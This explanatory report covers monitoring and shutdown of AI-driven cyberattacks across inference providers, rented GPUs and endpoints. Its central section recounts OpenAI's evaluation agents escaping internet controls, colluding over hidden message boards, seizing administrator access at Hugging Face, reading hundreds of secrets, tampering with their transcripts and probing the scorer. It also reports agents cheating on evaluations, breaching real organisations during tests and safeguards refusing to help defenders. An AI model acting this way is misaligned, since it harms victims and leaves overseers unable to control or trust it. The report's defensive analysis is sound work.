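# Detecting and interrupting AI-driven cyberattacks: monitoring and shutdown at inference providers, cloud GPUs and endpoints

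## What an AI-driven cyberattack runs on, and where it can be stopped

An AI-driven cyberattack is an intrusion into computer networks in which an AI agent chooses and carries out many of the steps, with or without a human directing it. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, see the results and choose its next step. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describe a September 2025 campaign called GTG-1002. In it, a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, against about thirty organisations. Agents have also acted against real targets without anyone telling them to. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained,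 unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Both kinds of attack need a model running on someone's hardware and a network path to the victim. The owners of the hardware and the path differ in what they can see and what they can switch off.

### The parts of an attack

The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. It cannot access a network on its own. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. For the most capable models, inference requires graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar AI chips, usually several at once because the weights can take up terabytes.

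The agent program is ordinary software that needs no special processor and would run on a laptop. It holds the goal, keeps a record of events so far and passes text between the model and the tools. The tools are on an attack machine, which may be the same laptop, a rented server or a computer that the attacker has hijacked. The targets are servers, office computers, phones and the accounts on them. Machines at the edge of a network are called endpoints, whether they are targets or launching points.

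These parts don't have to be near one another. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on offensive agents, describes an agent whose program sent text either to OpenAI's commercial service or to Ollama, software that runs open models. The program then extracted an action from the reply and ran it on a separate machine running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. The targets were practice machines, some local and some on a public training platform. The whole setup could run on a single GPU server, or the inference, the program and the attack machine could each run on a separate computer.

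Some attackers have put the program inside the victim's network. In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored attackers deployed against Ukrainian targets, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. LAMEHUG got its commands by querying a language model while it ran, instead of having them built in.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a security tester asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a practice network. The program sends the model a prompt containing the goal, a description of the available tools and anything learnt so far. The model's output includes a request, in an agreed format, to run one command, such as one that lists the machines on the network. The program extracts the command, runs it on the attack machine and gets back a list of addresses as text. It adds the list to its record and sends the longer record to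 the model as the next prompt.

The computer that runs the model repeatedly receives the goal and much of the history in readable form, so whoever controls that computer is in the best position to understand what the agent is doing. An attack also takes many turns, which gives defenders many chances to notice it. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) for a single attempt.

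Cutting off the model stops new decisions but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. A command that is already running continues, software planted on a victim's machine stays there, and a stolen password still works. The agent program stores the record of the attack, so it may be able to carry on with a different model.

### Sensors, actuators and the loop between them

A sensor is any means of noticing an attack, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories like harmful and harmless), a billing record, a network log or a decoy machine. An actuator is any means of slowing or stopping an attack, such as throttling an account (limiting how fast it can send requests), suspending the account, isolating a machine or switching off the power. The best sensor and the best actuator often belong to different organisations. For example, a hospital's logs may show an intrusion,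 but the company that can suspend the model account behind it may have no connection to the hospital.

Joining the two takes a loop of five steps: observe, identify, decide, act, and check that the action worked.

Observing produces a signal, such as a burst of unusual commands. Identifying turns that signal into a claim about what is happening and who is behind it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions for this step, including whether an agent or a human is acting, whether an agent is staying within its authorised limits, and whether an incident is isolated or part of a campaign. They think present methods are poorly equipped to answer them. Deciding means weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of cutting off a legitimate customer, such as a security tester who sends many of the same commands as an attacker. Acting is often technically the simplest step.

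After a model provider suspends an account, it can easily neglect to check whether the attack has stopped, because the requests from that account have. But the attack may be continuing on the victim's network or through another provider's servers, and the first provider may be unable to see either.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. The reasoning is that an agent that fails at one barrier will try again, and each new attempt gives the defender another chance to notice and expel it. Better detection therefore helps only if someone acts on it.

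### Three hosting cases

What anyone can see or cut off depends mostly on where the model runs. Three cases cover the ground:

(a) The attacker uses a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, through the developer's own service.

(b) The attacker uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on a third party's hardware. The third party may be an inference provider, which runs the model and sells access to it, or a cloud GPU provider, which rents processors to customers who choose what to run on them.

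(c) The attacker runs a model on private machines or on machines hijacked from somebody else.

| Case | Who can see prompts | Who can see only resource use | Who can cut off what |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Closed model, developer's service | The developer | Companies that rent hardware to the developer; network carriers | The developer: a request, an account, or the model for everyone |
| (b) Open-weight model, inference provider | The inference provider | Its hardware suppliers; network carriers | The inference provider: a request or an account |
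| (b) Open-weight model, rented GPUs | Ordinarily only the customer | The cloud GPU provider; network carriers | The cloud GPU provider: the rented machines or the account |
| (c) Private or hijacked machines | The attacker; the owner of a hijacked machine, if the owner inspects it | Network carriers and electricity suppliers | The owner: a hijacked machine. Carriers: its connection. Authorities: equipment they can find and lawfully seize |

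"Can see" in the table means technical ability. Whether a company actually keeps or reads its customers' prompts depends on contracts, law and cost. Resource use includes processor load, power draw, network traffic volume and the bill, none of which directly shows what a model is writing.

The large change is from case (a) to case (b). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after publication, but anyone who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that attacks using only open models leave no provider-side mechanism for monitoring or restricting use. This is true of the developer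 and of case (c), but too strong for case (b), because an inference provider that hosts an open model handles its customers' prompts just as a developer does and can close their accounts.

A single attack can involve more than one of these cases. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a campaign whose operators used an open DeepSeek model for reconnaissance and Anthropic's closed Claude for the harder work. In all three cases, the target's defenders can isolate machines and block connections wherever the model runs, but they see only the commands that arrive and have to infer the plan.

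### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

IAPS sorts countermeasures into four layers. Delay means slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, for instance by protecting model weights against theft. Defend means hardening the targets, mainly by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. Detect means identifying hostile agents at work, and disrupt means making them harder or more expensive to operate, degrading them or stopping them. This report is about monitoring and shutdown, which belong to the detect and disrupt layers. Delay and defend matter here mainly because they give defenders more time. IAPS says many of the measures it lists are still theoretical or untested.

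The institute designed the layers to counter highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), AI systems that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or months without continuous human oversight. A HACCA must be able to do at least what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to a million dollars. It must also keep itself running, which the institute breaks down into setting up its own infrastructure, coordinating its copies, acquiring computing power and money, avoiding detection and shutdown, and adapting. Someone could use a HACCA as a weapon, or it could carry out attacks of its own if its operators lost control of it.

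The concept is useful for thinking about shutdown because it shows that a self-sustaining agent still needs processors, payments and connections, most of which come from somebody who could refuse to provide them. The institute guesses that such systems will become feasible between 2028 and 2030, based on what it calls a naive extrapolation. This assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months in software engineering and every eight in cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the doubling time for cybersecurity at 4.7 months since late 2024 and adds that the two newest models tested exceeded even that trend. The same extrapolation would now give an earlier date, but it would be no less naive, because AISI's estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

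### What present systems can do

AISI's best-known test of a whole attack is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about twenty machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

No model had completed the range before April 2026. That month, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts by May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial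 control equipment.

The newest results AISI lists for the range are from July 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, so third parties can run the model on their own infrastructure. A model that can sometimes finish the range is therefore available in cases (b) and (c).

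The open models are also catching up. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026, tested before Kimi K3, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attempt doesn't cost much either. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Such sums would hardly stand out on a customer's bill, so billing records are of limited use for detecting a single attack.

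AISI notes that the evaluators tell the model to attack the range and give it network access at the start. The network has a deliberate path to the end and no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. For the July comparison, the evaluators also switched off the safeguards in the public versions of the American models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once somebody directs it and gives it access. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. AISI has also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed run may not always reflect the skill it appears to show.

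The range has no defenders, which is its most important limitation for studying interruption. It has no means of detecting or stopping an attack, so it shows how far an agent gets when nobody is watching. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent set of test networks published in June, comes closer to a monitored environment. In its tests, frontier systems exploited real web vulnerabilities, moved through simulated company networks, and altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. They also missed hidden entry points, varied widely between runs, struggled with long chains of steps after the first entry, and left warning signals when they faced defences.

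Models have improved since then. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. These scores don't measure whether the agent has become harder to detect.

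## The 2026 intrusions by laboratories' own agents: who noticed and who stopped them

In July 2026, AI agents spent a weekend inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face had defenders, unlike AISI's test range. Both companies later published detailed accounts, which together cover the case from the first signal to the last shutdown.

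Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They did not check how OpenAI had investigated or responded, so the times at which OpenAI noticed and acted come from its own account.

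| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Who held the signal | Time to act | What the action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees forbidden messages and internet access | OpenAI | OpenAI reports no action | Nothing |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network | OpenAI | Staff investigate but let the run continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | Alert after an internal server fails | OpenAI | Same day | The agents' use of that server, for about two days |
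| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine | Hugging Face | Probably two days or more | Access through the original flaws and stolen credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face | Within days of detection | Nothing directly |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 5 hours 34 minutes | Active ExploitGym runs |
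| 20 July | The companies match their evidence | Both | Four days after the disclosure | New ExploitGym runs and most outside connections |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the model family | OpenAI | Four to ten days after the alert | Remaining copies in use |

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI saw warning signs 46 days before its agents entered Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed that some agents, which were supposed to work separately, had begun leaving each other messages on an internal server. The team also saw that agents had gained forbidden internet access.

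The alert of 27 June was more specific. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The sensor and the tracing both worked, but the on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. It resumed cyber evaluations with the same kind of agents on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

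Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The delay may also have changed the agents. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. By his account, training of a new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, when the message board was already in use. That model later drove most of the attack. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of its training runs.

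Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have known where to look, because no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Only the operator can see that an agent is stuck on an impossible task, although this pattern is much easier to spot in hindsight.

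OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after studying the incident closely. The June alert also reached people who could have stopped the run, so the change in how staff must respond to alerts may matter more. They must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination for cases where nobody responds.

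Agents' records are not perfectly reliable evidence either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported some of the agent's actions, always on a small scale, because agents had learnt to tamper with the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use.

### What Hugging Face could see and stop

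The 27 July reconstruction, excerpted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face could not have seen all of these as they happened. It recovered them from the agents' logs on an outside machine and then compared them with its own records.

The agents spent the first two days mostly on that outside machine, where a customer of the cloud company Modal was running a test application. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives reconstructed daily counts: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The actions of the first two days, about 28% of those recorded, came before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine.

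The agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's production machines at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which taken literally means Monday 13 July at the earliest, about two days after the first leak. A language model that sorts security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the compromise. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed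 it down.

These measures may not have ended the attack, because the number of recorded actions had already halved on Sunday 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early that day, in two batches that had started at different times, but they do not know why. Hugging Face's measures closed off access that agents could have used again, but could not stop the agents themselves, which were running at OpenAI and were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

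An outside threat-intelligence service also had some of the evidence. In *Dead drops in public*, published by SC Media, the service reports that its automated monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories where agents were storing tools, command output and stolen files. It catalogued 544 objects uploaded over eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. These could have given defenders early evidence, but only if someone had recognised them as part of an intrusion in progress.

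Access to the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. After two weeks of work, Hugging Face inferred from the commands in its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the motive similarly. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, which means Hugging Face's inference was slightly off.

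### Why the match took until 20 July

Hugging Face saw thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments, with instructions passing through public services. When the company disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have been using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

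OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to its report, or on 16 July, according to Willison's timeline. It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. At that point it had no alert linking its own agents to Hugging Face.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own research servers, where agents based on a different internal model had reused material left behind by earlier agents. OpenAI initially had no reason to connect this to the intrusion it had read about three days before.

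On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learnt that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. The two companies connected their cases that day. The match depended on OpenAI finding the files and being willing to share what it had found.

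Shutting down the agents took much longer than identifying them. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert. Before then, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. One agent completed its assigned test three minutes before the shutdown began. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

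OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, days before the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, was introduced. By then it had blocked ExploitGym, but the models could still run elsewhere in the company. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the model family were shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the main model involved. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI owned the models and wanted them off, it needed ten days to find and stop every copy. It is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task.

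### Commercial models refused to help the victim

When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, it sent logs containing real attack commands and malicious code to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names them as Claude Opus and Fable.

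Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The company used analysis agents on more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. By its own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. The in-house analysis also avoided sending the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs outside the company.

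The refusals hindered the investigation but not the initial detection, which came earlier. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time lost. SANS, a security training organisation, nevertheless considers the refusals more important for defenders than the break-in itself. A safeguard that filters requests by content has trouble distinguishing investigators from attackers, because investigators have to submit the same commands that an attacker would use.

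Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident. It does not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards. This is good advice for a company that already runs AI models, but a hospital or small business may have neither the hardware nor the staff. Providers can also give trusted defenders wider access to their models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These would help most if defenders were approved before an attack, because checking who they are takes time.

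The lack of developer control over open-weight models makes them useful to attackers, but it also let Hugging Face investigate without waiting for anyone's permission.

### Longer delays in two other cases

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. In another case involving OpenAI, the delay was much longer. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Ten to forty of those days came after OpenAI knew, so better sensors could have removed only part of the delay. The rest depended on how quickly OpenAI investigated and decided to notify the government.

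Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that misconfigured evaluations had also let Anthropic's models break into real organisations. The evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, about three months or more after the earliest evaluation. That gap doesn't show how long detection took, because a company may notice an incident well before announcing it.

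| Case | First access | Operator aware | Victim or public informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it; public disclosure on 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government informed on 10 September |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Evaluations dated back to April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July |

Investigators could trace all of these agents to an owner that wanted them stopped. OpenAI searched its own systems, gave Hugging Face the credentials it had found and shut down its models. A criminal group would do none of this, and if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, there would be no cooperative operator. A human attacker might also take more care to hide than the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. Those agents left extensive logs, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive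 human reviewers.

The nine days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face case may make detection by a model's operator look harder than it usually is. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it applies to customers' requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It reports that those classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe.

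## Monitoring and cut-off at inference providers

The classifiers that OpenAI had switched off for its own tests are only one of the ways to detect misuse of a commercial model. An inference provider also knows something about who opened an account, how the account is used over days or weeks, and which other accounts resemble it, and it can have staff investigate suspicious cases. All of these methods rely on text and records that pass through the provider's servers, so the provider sees the victim's network only as the agent describes it.

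### What a provider can notice

Providers check identity before the first prompt by collecting an email address, a means of payment and sometimes a company name or identity document. This gives them a name to attach to later activity. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the published controls of four large vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) as they stood in May 2026. All four can trace a request to an account, but this falls short of full know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify the customer's identity. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in defined circumstances. OpenAI raises a customer's usage limits in steps as the customer pays more, from $5 to $1,000, but an attacker can meet these spending thresholds as easily as a start-up can.

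Proof of a background in security would not show that a user is legitimate either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another.

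An automatic classifier assigns a category or a score to a prompt, an output or both. The provider chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the request or flags the account for review. Ansari shows that vendors arrange this differently. Anthropic filters on its own servers, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers set thresholds for some categories of harm. OpenAI runs its own classifiers and also offers a free moderation service that developers can call before or after the main request. An optional filter helps a developer whose users misbehave, but a developer who is the attacker can leave it off.

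A single request often carries too little information to classify. For example, a command that lists the open services on a server is the same whether or not the server's owner approved it. Attacks are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, gives no error rates for the company's cyber classifiers. Ansari records whether a filter is in commercial use but does not report how accurate it is.

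OpenAI's claim that its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym output is encouraging but hard to check, as is Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on those models, but attackers may also have had less access to the models or gone unnoticed.

Providers can look for patterns in the timing and volume of an account's requests, the tools they call for, and the balance between input and output. These patterns can justify suspicion of the account even when every request looks harmless. Providers already count tokens for billing, so some of this data costs them nothing extra. During GTG-1002, Anthropic saw sustained rates of several operations a second and a large gap between the data going in and the text coming out. The gap indicated that the model was sifting stolen files rather than explaining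 things to a person.

Authorised penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission, can produce similar patterns. One Russian-speaking criminal kept a scope file for each target, much as professional testers record what they are allowed to attack.

Comparing accounts can reveal one operation behind several customers. The provider groups accounts that share payment details, network addresses, prompts or tool configurations, and examines each cluster together. Anthropic connected several clusters to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, although the affiliates seemed to have their own tools and working methods. Similarity alone can mislead, because a consultant and a criminal who use the same public attack framework, such as PentAGI, will send similar requests.

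Human investigators review flagged accounts, tips and records from outside the company, then judge who is responsible, which accounts to close and whom to warn. This is the slowest form of monitoring, but unlike the software, investigators can ask the supposed client whether it ordered a security test. The client's answer may still mislead them. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

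### How Anthropic found and cut off GTG-1002

The operators of GTG-1002 tried to make each request look harmless. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave these to separate copies of the agent without the wider context. The roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

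People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which were moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords, and deciding what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

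Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not explain how it counted. In the two examples, humans account for between about 1% and 14% of the time, while Anthropic puts their share of total effort at 10–20%. The estimate is evidently not a simple measure of time in those examples.

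According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack finally triggered detection. In other words, the account-level pattern of activity exposed the attack after checks on individual requests had failed to. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and investigated it over the next ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went undetected.

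The bans may have come too late for some victims. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had handed lasting access to other teams once their first intrusions had met their goals, and those teams would not have needed Claude to keep using that access. Besides monitoring, Claude's errors helped limit the damage. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

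Outside researchers could verify little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search for the same intruder. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. BleepingComputer asked for technical information but got no answer. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about the automation figure. Anthropic says it has high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report contains no evidence readers could use to test this. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that defenders had received no hint of the basis for the attribution.

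These criticisms weaken the 80–90% figure and the attribution more than the account of the cut-off, because Anthropic could observe its own customers' requests directly and could ban those customers without knowing who they worked for. The missing indicators also left other companies with nothing to search for in their own records. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators, such as network addresses, for several cases.

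### From a refusal to a complete halt

A provider can respond in ways that affect one request, one customer or everyone. The table runs from the mildest to the strongest.

| Action | When it takes effect | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | During the request | The account; the agent can try again |
| Rate limit | At the first request over the limit | The attack, at a slower pace |
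| Loss of tool access | At the next use of a tool that the provider hosts | Tools on the attacker's own machines |
| Key revocation | At the next request with that key | Other keys; any malware that stole the key |
| Account suspension | At the next request from the account | Other accounts and other companies' models |
| Withdrawal of a model version | Usually after notice to customers | Other versions and other models |
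| Halt of all inference | Once the provider has found and stopped every copy | Other companies' models and open-weight models |

None of these actions removes software from a victim's network or makes a stolen password useless.

Refusals are fast because the system issues them before it completes the answer. Anthropic marks refusals so that the customer's program can recognise them automatically. This helps honest developers, but it also lets an agent program react to a refusal without a person reading it.

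The effect of a rate limit depends on the customer's tier. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute in May 2026 and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000. GTG-1002 ran at several operations a second, which is at least 120 requests a minute if each operation took one request. On a single account, that rate would have exceeded the lowest limit but been far below the highest. Throttling is most useful when investigators are unsure, because it gives them time and does little lasting harm to a legitimate customer.

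Withdrawing tools works well only where the provider runs them. OpenAI offers an isolated environment where agents can run commands, so it can close that environment. For Anthropic's command-line and computer-use tools, customers supply the environment, so Anthropic cannot close it.

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show which account should pay. Revoking a stolen key is more precise than closing the account, but it also interrupts the real owner's software, and the thief may regain access. Anthropic describes criminals who set up websites offering cheap access to AI models and persuaded visitors to install malware that stole their keys and login sessions. If a victim reset the credentials, the malware collected the new ones.

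Suspending an account stops everything the attacker was doing through it, but it has to happen quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's published policy allows it to throttle, suspend or terminate access. If staff try these measures one at a time and wait to see whether each works, a three-hour attack may be over before they terminate access.

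How much a suspension disrupts an attack depends on how much the attacker still needs the model. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware when they had. Cutting off the model stops the rebuilding until the group finds another model. The group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Such jobs can be ordinary code that doesn't need a model, in which case a suspension wouldn't stop them.

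A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, contaminated one victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back. A provider that suspends an attacker's account therefore needs to warn the victim too. It can often give a detailed warning, because an agent's requests often list what it has stolen and where it has left backdoors.

Withdrawing a model version affects every customer who uses it. The vendor procedures that Ansari cites are mostly for planned retirement. OpenAI, for example, emails customers in advance and gives them time to move to another model. Google also has procedures for revoking access to certain powerful models. Ansari defines an off-switch to include shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe, but cites no vendor procedure for such an emergency halt. OpenAI needed ten days in July 2026 to find every copy of one model family inside its own company,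 so a provider that wants to be able to shut down in an emergency has to keep an inventory of what is running and practise using it.

A complete halt would also cut off AI access for some of the people responding to the attack. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from GTG-1002.

### An attack split between two companies' models

Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against nine Mexican government agencies. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' materials in late February. Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, helped investigate the part of the attack aimed at a municipal water and drainage utility, and describes it in *AI in the Breach*. According to Gambit, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers stole hundreds of millions of citizen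 records and compromised thousands of servers. They failed to get into the utility's operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

Press accounts differ on how many people used AI to steal the Mexican government data and for how long. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a single unknown user active for about a month. A later Live Science article, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, describes a small group active for two and a half months.

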